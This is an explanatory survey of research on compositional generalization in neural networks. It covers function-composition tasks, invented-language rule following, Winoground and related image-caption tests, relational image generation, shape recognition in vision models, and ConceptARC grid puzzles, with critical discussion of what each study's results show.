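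A sequence of functions can be new to a network yet give the same output as a sequence it was trained on. Suppose one function keeps only the vowels in a string and another returns the string's most frequent letter. For "banana", both orders give "a", so a network trained on one order can get the other right without combining the functions in the new order. For "pepper", the results differ. Keeping the vowels first gives "e", while taking the most frequent letter first gives "p", which the vowel function then removes, leaving an empty string.

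This explained most of the success of the networks that gave only final results. Their accuracy was near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and roughly 80% when every test sequence had one. In a version where the functions were random letter substitutions and no two sequences were equivalent, these networks got exactly 0%, while those that wrote out each step were nearly perfect.

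Writing out the steps didn't remove the need for variety in training. Both kinds of network did worse the more the positions of the functions in the test differed from those in training, for instance when a function that had rarely come first in training often came first in the test.

Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of short computer programs. The model improved substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as those in the test, and only slightly when it didn't. They caution that real programs differ in too many ways for this experiment to isolate the cause of the improvement. Still, a benchmark may be testing memory if its combinations are new only in the sense that nobody has written them in that order.

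The kind of feedback also makes some difference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One trained the model to imitate correct answers token by token, and the other added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers as a whole. On SCAN's test of longer action sequences, Llama's score rose from 11.9% to 18.5% when only fully correct answers earned a reward, and to 23.4% when partly correct ones did too. On COGS, its score rose from 81.1% to at most 83.9%.

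These gains came mostly from the model more often giving correct answers it could already produce. When Fu and Liu drew ten answers to each of the longer SCAN commands from an 8-billion-parameter model, at least one was right for 23.8% of commands after imitation alone and 23.8% to 24.4% after reinforcement learning. The model still failed on most of the longer commands, although it was trained on much of the internet and SCAN has only 13 words.

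A program wrapped around the model can do some of the combining. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) kept long documents outside the model, which wrote code to split a document into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model and assemble the answers. After training on short tasks, the system did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the model alone improved less. Each call to the model stayed short and familiar. Because the code did the recombining, this is evidence about the whole system more than about the network, although the model had to write suitable code.

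### What these tests leave out

A SCAN command lists the actions and their order, so a network only has to interpret it. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) object to this and two other common simplifications: the parts of a command barely affect one another, and many tests measure little more than whether a network can handle longer sequences.

In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network receives two 6 × 6 grids of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Moves shift a row or column, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. One move can undo part of another, so the network has to learn how moves interact and work backwards from the goal.

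Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of the problems in an ordinary held-out test but only 55.3% of those in TranSGrid, which included more moves that partly cancelled each other out. The gap remained even on problems whose solutions were no longer than those in training. When the researchers limited the interactions between moves, or gave the network all but the last move, scores rose to roughly the level of the ordinary test.

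This is good evidence that high scores on tests like SCAN are a poor guide to performance on problems in which the parts interact. It is weaker evidence that the networks lacked the relevant concepts, because finding a route between two grids also requires search. Someone can know what each turn of a Rubik's cube does and still be unable to solve it. The networks were also small, with at most 88 million parameters, and were trained only on this task.

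Lake and Baroni chose every training example, so they knew that their networks had never seen "jump twice". But researchers can rarely be sure that a combination is new to a foundation model trained on most public text. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this problem combination leakage. SCAN has been public since 2017, so current models may have seen both its commands and its answers.

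Their solution is to show the model every case and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 pattern. There are two options for each letter, which makes 16 strings, and each letter controls four of the cells. A program that uses this rule needs eight entries, one for each option, linking one letter to four cells. A program that simply stores the cases needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells. Counting letters and cells, the sizes are

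$$8 \times (1 + 4) = 40 \quad \text{and} \quad 16 \times (4 + 16) = 320$$

The score runs from 0 for a program no better than the stored table to 100 for one that uses the rule perfectly, with a penalty for each wrong pattern. The reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row, 57 for a square block, 27 for a column and 1 for four scattered cells. Its programs for scattered cells had almost no errors but an average size of 318, so it had essentially written out the table. For rows, GPT-4o wrote compact programs, of size 47, that got nearly all 16 patterns wrong.

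The rule has the same form in all four versions, so someone who understood that each letter controls four cells could apply it in any of them. Scattered cells are harder to spot, including for people. But the 16 cases gave o3-mini all the information it needed, because comparing each cell with each letter across them reveals the rule. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

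### Red vehicles, small elephants and turncoats

Combining an adjective with a noun is one of the simplest kinds of recombination, but what the phrase implies depends on both words. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 12 models on such phrases in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* and compared the models' answers with their internal representations. They also tested whether models can tell if a sentence remains true without its adjective. For example, "The alleged thief was arrested" might be true even if "The thief was arrested" is false. Another test was whether models know that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't.

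The models' answers were erratic. On the coat questions, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma2 got 77% right and the 9-billion-parameter version got 45%. On the sentences, LLaMA2 7B scored 78 out of 100, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Probes of the models' internal states did better than chance across models and layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent how the phrases combine but don't reliably use that information in their answers.

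The scores themselves suggest a more mundane explanation for part of this gap. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the vehicle and animal questions. The measure, called F1, combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true "yes" cases it finds, does the same for "no", and averages the two. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that always says "yes" scores

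$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

These five models therefore probably gave the same answer to every question. If so, their scores show that the prompt failed to elicit usable answers, but provide very little evidence about the models' knowledge of elephants.

Another weakness is that a probe could do well just by detecting which adjective is present, since "red" usually carries over to the broader category and "small" often doesn't. This would only require knowledge of single words, not of their combination. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they made no causal intervention.

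### Rules for languages that don't exist

Researchers can make it unlikely that a model has seen a combination before by inventing a language in which the right answers look wrong. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of such languages to models in ordinary English, without giving examples of correct output.

The test uses instructions whose meaning conflicts with familiar word patterns. Normally, both favour the same answer, so a good answer could come from either. If an instruction requires letters or words that almost never occur together, a model that only continues familiar patterns should stray from the instruction.

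In one translation task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language, but "-jx" does so in the second:

| Tense | Ending in the first language | Ending in the second language | Meaning in the second language if copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx | Future |
| Present | -jx | -kz | Past |
| Future | -kz | -qw | Present |

A model has to identify each tense and then find the new ending for it, because repeating the endings from the prompt gets every tense wrong. The full task combines about 15 such requirements, including changes to vocabulary and word order. A harder version has about 17 and doesn't allow the answer to reuse any symbol from the prompt, so "two", for instance, has to become "2".

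Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning, OLMo-2-32B, and the base version of Llama-3-70B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They collected 50 outputs per task from each. Besides translating, the models wrote stories from three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and the third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it.

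The first three columns of figures in the table give the median share of rare pairs in the stories. The last two give a rough translation score from 0 to 1, which averages exact matches with closeness to the correct answer.

| Model | English story | Pairs only listed | Story in the new language | Translation | Harder translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3% | 8% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
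| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0% | 4% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3 base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Qwen's share is 8% with its English reasoning included and 63% without it. Every model except Llama used the pairs far more when the instructions called for them than when the prompt only listed them, so repetition of the prompt can't explain the result. But a story made of rare pairs may still be meaningless, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

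In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb, ending in "-qw", to each main verb. When the prompt asked for a second verb unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less similar verbs. This result is harder to attribute to surface patterns, because verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings.

The translations are the best evidence because they have answer keys. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the key exactly, which is very unlikely by chance with 15 or more requirements. For the other models, Zimmerman and colleagues rely more on outputs being closer to the key than random strings were. This is a weak test in the easier version, where copying parts of the prompt could bring an output closer to the key. Copying can't help in the harder version, and OLMo and Llama did no better than random strings on it.

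To check for contamination, the researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search everything GPT-4o was trained on, but invented rules with so many parts are unlikely to have appeared anywhere.

Zimmerman and colleagues present the results as an existence proof. They argue against the strong version of the stochastic parrot view, according to which surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model writes. If some outputs follow an instruction that goes against those patterns, that version is false, no matter how often models fail at other times. They don't claim that models reason or understand language as people do. Because they looked only at outputs, they also don't claim to know what the models' internal representations are like, or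 whether a model that fails a translation missed the rule or couldn't carry it out.

The existence proof holds for Qwen with reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues extend the conclusion to base models on much weaker evidence. Llama used rare pairs about as infrequently when writing in the new language as when the prompt merely listed them. Its clearest sign of following a rule was its choice of less similar verbs.

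## Sentences and pictures with the same parts in different relations

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A system that registers only which things are present can't tell them apart. Suppose it represents a sentence by averaging a list of numbers $v(w_i)$ for each of its $n$ words:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(w_i)$$

A sum doesn't depend on word order, so both sentences get the same $r$. This system could still find a photograph of a dog biting a man in a large collection, because few other photographs would contain a dog, a man and a bite. To reveal the flaw, researchers have to keep the parts the same and change only how they relate.

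### Two pictures and two captions

To do this for images, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, wrote 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. Both captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gives each combination of caption $C$ and image $I$ a number $s(C, I)$ for how well they match. If $C_0$ belongs with $I_0$ and $C_1$ with $I_1$, the model can earn three scores:

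- Text score: it prefers the right caption for each image, so $s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_1,I_0)$ and $s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)$.
- Image score: it prefers the right image for each caption, so $s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_0,I_1)$ and $s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0)$.
- Group score: it meets all four conditions.

A model that produced random numbers would earn the text score a quarter of the time, because it would have to get two independent comparisons right, each with a 50% chance. The same is true of the image score. For the group score, both correct combinations must get higher numbers than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four numbers meet this condition, so the model would earn the group score one time in six.

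Suppose a model gives these numbers:

| Caption | Image of plants around a bulb | Image of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The model gives the correct caption a higher score than the wrong one for each image, so it earns the text score. But it gives the image on the left a higher score for both captions, so it fails the image score and therefore the group score.

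Crowdworkers set the human baseline by judging whether a single caption matched a single image. These were their results and those of some of the better models in 2022:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

Every model's group score was below chance. Random numbers would get one in six, while a model that always scores the same image higher, whichever caption it is given, would get zero. The low scores therefore suggest a fixed preference for one image, not that the models had the relations backwards.

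Thrush and colleagues found such preferences where both images came from the same photo shoot. Most models had a group score of zero on these examples, perhaps because the part of the network that processes images couldn't tell similar photographs apart. If so, those models would have failed whether or not they had the concept "surrounding".

CLIP did best on 26 examples with short captions such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", with a text score of 81% compared with 77% for people. But the swap changes what the words mean, so a model can do well on these examples without much grasp of relations.

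Winoground also tests other abilities. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) classified 19.5% of the examples as requiring complex reasoning and 12.5% as containing unusual text. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) notes that the test is awkward to run on models that generate text, because they don't normally produce a score for how well a caption matches an image. A tester can instead ask the model whether the caption fits and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

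Newer models do far better, and *Test-Time Matching* (2025), by Yinglun Zhu and colleagues, reports that GPT-4.1 exceeded the human score. Their method compares the total scores for the two possible pairings of captions with images. In the lightbulb example, where the model failed the group score, the correct pairing totals 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the incorrect one totals 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. So some models that fail the group score do detect the relation.

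The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The method uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, while the crowdworkers saw one combination at a time. Guessing between two pairings would also be right half the time. Thrush and colleagues suspected that people would score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together.

### Captions as bags of words

In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures with a much larger test of more than 50,000 cases. A model might be given a picture of a horse eating grass and have to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP got about 60% of the questions about relations right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that such models often treat a caption as an unordered "bag of words".

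This is unsurprising given how CLIP is trained. The model learns to match each image with its own caption from among the captions of many other images. Those captions mostly mention different things, so the words alone usually identify the right one, and learning their order helps little. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues added captions with swapped words to the training as wrong answers, accuracy on relations rose to 81%.

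But their test was flawed because a model could reject the caption about grass eating a horse as implausible without looking at the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023), by Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, showed that text-only models could beat vision-language models on several tests of this kind by choosing the more plausible or grammatical caption. The same weakness let a text-only model answer questions about chest X-rays. Winoground doesn't have this weakness because each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a model that always prefers the same caption gets a text score of zero.

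Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible. They filtered the examples until a preference for plausible or grammatical text no longer favoured the right answer, which brought the text-only models down to about chance. On the resulting test, vision-language models did well when the wrong caption named a different object, but much worse when it swapped two objects or their attributes. Training on swapped captions also improved scores less than it had on the older tests, where some of the gain had probably come from learning to spot odd sentences.

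### Drawing the relation

An image generator has the same problem in reverse. Given the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut", it may draw the more familiar scene of an astronaut riding a horse, which has the right parts in the wrong relation.

Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman tested DALL-E 2 in 2022 on 15 basic relations, including "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping". They showed the pictures to 169 people, who judged that only about 22% matched the prompts.

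Human judges are slow, so many later tests use software. GenEval, released in 2023, includes prompts that place one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. An object-detection program finds both objects in the picture and checks their positions. Published scores on these prompts rose from 10% for DALL-E 2 to 43% for DALL-E 3. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 reached 75%, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image trained with reinforcement learning reached 87%. On prompts that give two objects different colours, GPT Image 1 was right only 61% of the time.

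This is a large improvement, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Amita Kamath and colleagues found in *GenEval 2* (2025) that the original test's automatic verdicts could differ from human judgements by as much as 17.7 percentage points for newer generators. "Left of" is also easier to draw than "helping", because a generator can place two unrelated objects side by side, whereas for "helping" it must show who is doing what for whom.

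### Swapped roles in brains and language models

Sentences can be used to test relations without depending on vision. In the brain-imaging study *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki compared how people and language models organise sentences with similar words but different meanings. They wrote six groups of 18 related sentences. One group starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In a swapped version, the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

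Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a scanner. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then calculated the correlation between these two sets of similarities. The correlation falls if swapped sentences have nearly the same representations in the model but different patterns of activity in the brain.

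They compared four kinds of representation:

- The average of the word vectors, which ignores order.
- The sentence vectors of five transformers, with the correlations averaged.
- A graph of how the parts of the sentence relate.
- A hybrid that sorts words by their role, such as who acts and who is acted on, before comparing them.

Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs from within the same group, with brain activity taken from the language network:

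| Representation | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers did better than averaging the words, so their representations carry some information about structure. But they scored swapped sentences as more alike than people did, and the hybrid matched both the brain data and people's ratings better than the transformers did. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence meaning in the way the brain does.

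The brain results are hard to interpret because all the correlations with brain activity were small, and even people's own ratings of meaning had a correlation of almost zero. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks encouraged different kinds of reading, since the raters compared pairs of sentences and the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

The study gives even less reason to think that language models can't tell who did what. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any of the representations achieved. The hybrid also succeeded partly because GPT-4 labelled the roles in each sentence. Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers can represent and use roles.

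The study measured a single vector summarising each sentence, but a model can hold information that barely affects such a summary. In four other language models, the overall similarity of two sentences reflected their grammar but not whether the roles were reversed. Yet some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reliably distinguished the roles.

### Objects recognised by their overall shape

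A picture of a cat is also an arrangement of parts. A network could recognise the cat from its fur and an ear without detecting how the parts fit together, much as a bag-of-words model ignores word order.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* that separated an object's outline from its surface details. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 neural networks. Some were black silhouettes, which keep the outline and remove everything inside it. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind showed many small copies of the object, which preserved its details but destroyed the overall outline.

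When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. None reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions.

*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale. But it also gives training that rewards attention to texture as the leading explanation, and lists different training data among the possible remedies. Finding the weakness in 200 networks shows that it is common, but doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

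A network can be poor at recognising silhouettes without relying on texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the outer contour showed the shape, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. They favoured shape slightly but often named neither. People asked to name the shape did so in 87% of trials. The networks received no such instruction, but even counting either answer as correct, they scored only about 61%.

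The closest visual counterpart to Winoground is a test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same local pieces, rearranged to show different objects. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, so it can't succeed by identifying the pieces alone. As a check, the researchers also tested a network that processes only small patches, and it scored at chance.

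The researchers tested 86 networks, whose scores varied widely. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP2, which learned from images with captions, were among the best. When the researchers stopped distant parts of an image from influencing one another inside the high-scoring networks, performance collapsed. This is good evidence that those networks use the overall arrangement of the picture, although it doesn't show that they use it as people do.

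### Easy questions and consistent answers

Most of the networks in these shape tests are specialised for vision. The most recent evidence on the leading general models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions, some with images, are easy for people, but the researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

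Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the exam's questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

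A model that lacked a concept should fail most of the questions in a family that depends on it. If the top models' errors had clustered this way, about 3% of families would have contained nearly all of them, and the consistency score would have stayed close to 97%. Instead, about 14% of families contained an error, which suggests that only about a fifth of the answers in those families were wrong (3% divided by 14%). Each of the five models also answered at least one question correctly in every family. The errors look much more like occasional slips than missing concepts, although a model can sometimes get a small number, such as a count of mugs, right by luck.

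The errors also suggest a problem with perception. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. We would expect this if the model had misread the picture, because reasoning can't restore a detail the model missed. If a model reports the wrong colour for the third letter of a word, the mistake probably comes from reading the image rather than from interpreting "third".

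But perception and concepts are hard to separate when the question is about a relation. To count the mugs without steam, a model has to link each wisp of steam to the right mug. It could detect all the mugs and steam and still miscount, just as CLIP can detect a horse and some grass without distinguishing which is eating the other. Kelly and colleagues' category of visual perception includes such errors but doesn't identify which step failed.

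A direct check would be to describe the same scene in words, listing each mug and whether steam rises from it. If the model then counts correctly, it can apply the concept, and the fault lies in how it gets information from the picture. If it still miscounts, better vision alone won't fix the error.

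## Grid puzzles built around a single concept

A researcher can show a model the same grid puzzle as a picture or as rows of digits, which helps to separate difficulty seeing the grid from difficulty understanding the concept. The solver also has to work out the puzzle's unstated rule from examples.

François Chollet published the best-known collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. In the usual text version, each digit stands for a colour. In this small example, 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 3 is green:

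```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Before    2 2 2 0 1     0 0 2 2 2     1 0 0 0 0
          2 1 2 0 0     1 0 2 1 2     0 2 2 2 2
          2 2 2 0 0     0 0 2 2 2     0 2 0 1 2
                                      0 2 2 2 2

After     2 2 2 0 1     0 0 2 2 2     ?
          2 3 2 0 0     1 0 2 3 2
          2 2 2 0 0     0 0 2 2 2
```

The natural rule is that blue cells inside the red frame turn green, so the 1 inside the frame in the test grid should become a 3. But another rule fits both examples: a blue cell turns green if it has red on all four sides. That rule fails on the test grid, where the frame is wider and the blue cell has black on its left. If the test had used another 3 × 3 frame, both rules would have given the right answer.

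One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a solver has the concept "inside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, 2023) addresses this with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts and three test grids per task. The tasks for "inside and outside" have different rules, such as recolouring, removing or counting whatever lies inside a shape. Someone who has the concept can use it in all of them, but a solver without it would need a different trick for each task and would probably fail on some.

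The tasks are meant to be easy for people. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people got 91% of the grids right, the winning program from an ARC competition got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%.

### The rules behind correct grids

By 2025, reasoning models had caught up with people on such puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined whether the models were using the intended concepts. They gave the 480 test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. They then classified these rules, and those people had written in the 2023 study, as intended, unintended (fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect (doesn't fit the examples).

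The table shows the share of grids each solver got right and the kinds of rule behind those correct grids. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python code, while people saw coloured pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
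| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The 73% for people counts only first attempts, which is probably why it is lower than the earlier 91%. The human figures also exclude the 19% of rules behind correct grids that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been shortcuts, about 26% of people's correct grids would have lacked the intended rule, nearly the same as o3's 27%. That assumption is extreme, but the gap between people and models is less certain than it looks in the table.

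Many of the models' shortcuts treated the digits that stand for colours as numerical values, although the digits are arbitrary labels. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. People looking at a coloured picture never see these digits. They might use the same shortcuts if they were given digits, but nobody has tested this.

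Some unintended rules come close to the concept. For an "inside and outside" task, Gemini proposed removing any magenta cell next to a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. An open path to the edge is a reasonable way to define being outside a closed shape, but the rule is imperfect because it would not remove the middle cell of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block that lies outside the shape. Unintended rules therefore include both accidental patterns and unusual ways of expressing the right idea.

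In the published percentages, o3 was also less accurate when it used shortcuts. Its grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples.

All this assumes that a stated rule reflects how the model produced its grid. That assumption is reasonable but unproven. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they could assess. But the rules weren't stable across repeated runs. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

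### Digits, pictures and symbols

All three models did far worse with pictures than with digits. With pictures, o3 got 29% of the grids right, Claude 7% and Gemini 6%. But they often found the intended rule and then failed to produce the right grid. Gemini, for example, stated the intended rule for 24% of the picture puzzles.

For o3, the two measures compare as follows:

| Input to o3 | Correct grids | Intended rules |
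|---|---|---|
| Digits | 76% | 57% |
| Pictures | 29% | 40% |

Switching from text to pictures cut the number of grids o3 got right by more than half, but it cut the number of times o3 found the intended rule by less than a third. Grid scores therefore overstated how often o3 had found the concept in text and understated it in pictures. Much of the trouble with pictures was perception, since the models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. o3 used Python to analyse the images, and it scored only 6% on pictures when it couldn't run it.

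Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the original ARC tasks and a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A solver that treats the digits as labels for colours should do equally well with digits or symbols. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits during training, although rows of punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to read. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC tasks it had solved with digits, so shortcuts that rely on numbers can't explain all its successes.

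### New tasks from interchangeable parts

Ten tasks per concept is a small sample, and models may have seen them in training. To produce many more, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues wrote the task generator described in *ConceptARC at Scale*. It builds each task from three parts:

- A layout sets the scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots in and around it.
- A selector picks out what will change, such as the dots inside the rectangle.
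- An action changes what the selector picked out, such as by turning it green.

This combination makes an "inside and outside" task. If the selector instead picks objects above a reference object, the result is an "above and below" task. The generator allows only combinations that fit the concept.

The resulting collection, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. Reviewers checked every task and corrected the 6.2% with inconsistent or ambiguous rules. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts identified them correctly for 96.75% of the tasks, so the concepts are generally recognisable to people. But the study doesn't report how well people solve the tasks.

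The best of eight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It got all ten right in only 23.17% of tasks. Suppose it had the same chance of success on every grid and its errors were independent. It would then have got all ten right in only about 1% of tasks:

$$0.6348^{10} \approx 0.011$$

At the other extreme, if the model had either applied the task's rule perfectly or failed completely on every task, it would have got all ten grids right in 63.48% of tasks. The real figure lies between the two, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, but far from completely. It got no grids right in about 7% of tasks. In the remaining 70%, it got some right and some wrong, averaging about 5.8 right out of ten.

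Slips in writing out a grid could explain some of these mixed results, but they seem unlikely to explain all of them, because they would have to spoil about 42% of the grids in the mixed tasks. The model answered each test grid separately, so it had to infer the rule again each time and may have settled on different rules. Or it may have found a partial rule, like the one about red on all four sides, that worked for only some grids.

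More examples can make a network much more consistent. When VARC, a small network with about 18 million parameters, was trained on the three examples from each task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it got 77.4% of the grids right and solved all ten in 58.3% of tasks. If its errors had been independent, that accuracy would have given all ten in only about 8% of tasks. Three examples were enough for the reviewers to identify a single rule, but VARC's inductive bias apparently didn't favour that rule until more examples had ruled out the alternatives.

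### Which concepts were hard

Qwen3.5-27B did best on "center" (83%), "extend to boundary" (81%) and "complete shape" (77%). It did worst on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). The researchers note that the low-scoring concepts require comparing or counting objects, while many of the high-scoring ones depend mainly on position.

Its average on the original ConceptARC was much higher, at 86.67%. Contamination is one possible cause of the gap, because the original tasks have been public since 2023 and the researchers judged the new ones to be no harder. The model scored lower on the new tasks for all 16 concepts, as one would expect if it had seen the old ones.

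But the size of the drop varied widely between concepts. Scores fell from 79% to 77% on "complete shape" and from 96% to 36% on "same and different". All the old tasks became public together, so contamination alone doesn't readily explain such a difference. The format probably contributed to the drop on "count", from 91% to 33%. The old tasks usually ask for the number as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as a stripe over the original grid. A model could count correctly in both cases and still fail to draw the stripe. VARC, which had seen none of the old tasks, also did very badly on "count" and "order", which suggests that the new versions are hard in themselves.

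### Operations inside the network

The researchers also examined how the models represent tasks. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read the third example, when it had enough information to infer the rule. For each task, they averaged this over eight different sets of examples to get a representation $h$. They then measured how often two tasks with a shared label are closer together than two tasks without one:

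$$P\big(d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two representations. Tasks $i$ and $j$ have the same label, such as the action "recolour", while $k$ has a different one. If the label made no difference, the result would be 50%.

The network's early layers grouped tasks mostly by layout, but by layer 39 the action mattered most to the grouping. The table also includes VARC, which learns a separate representation for each task during training.

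| Shared label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

To check whether tasks with the same action were close together merely because their grids look alike, the researchers compared only tasks with similar-looking grids. Qwen's figure for actions fell slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%. Measurements of the grids' visible features, without the model, gave 60%.

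These groups are plausibly another kind of abstraction. "Recolour", "remove" and "move" each apply to new shapes and scenes, so they are concepts too, even though the benchmark sorts its tasks differently. They are useful to a model that has to produce the changed grid.

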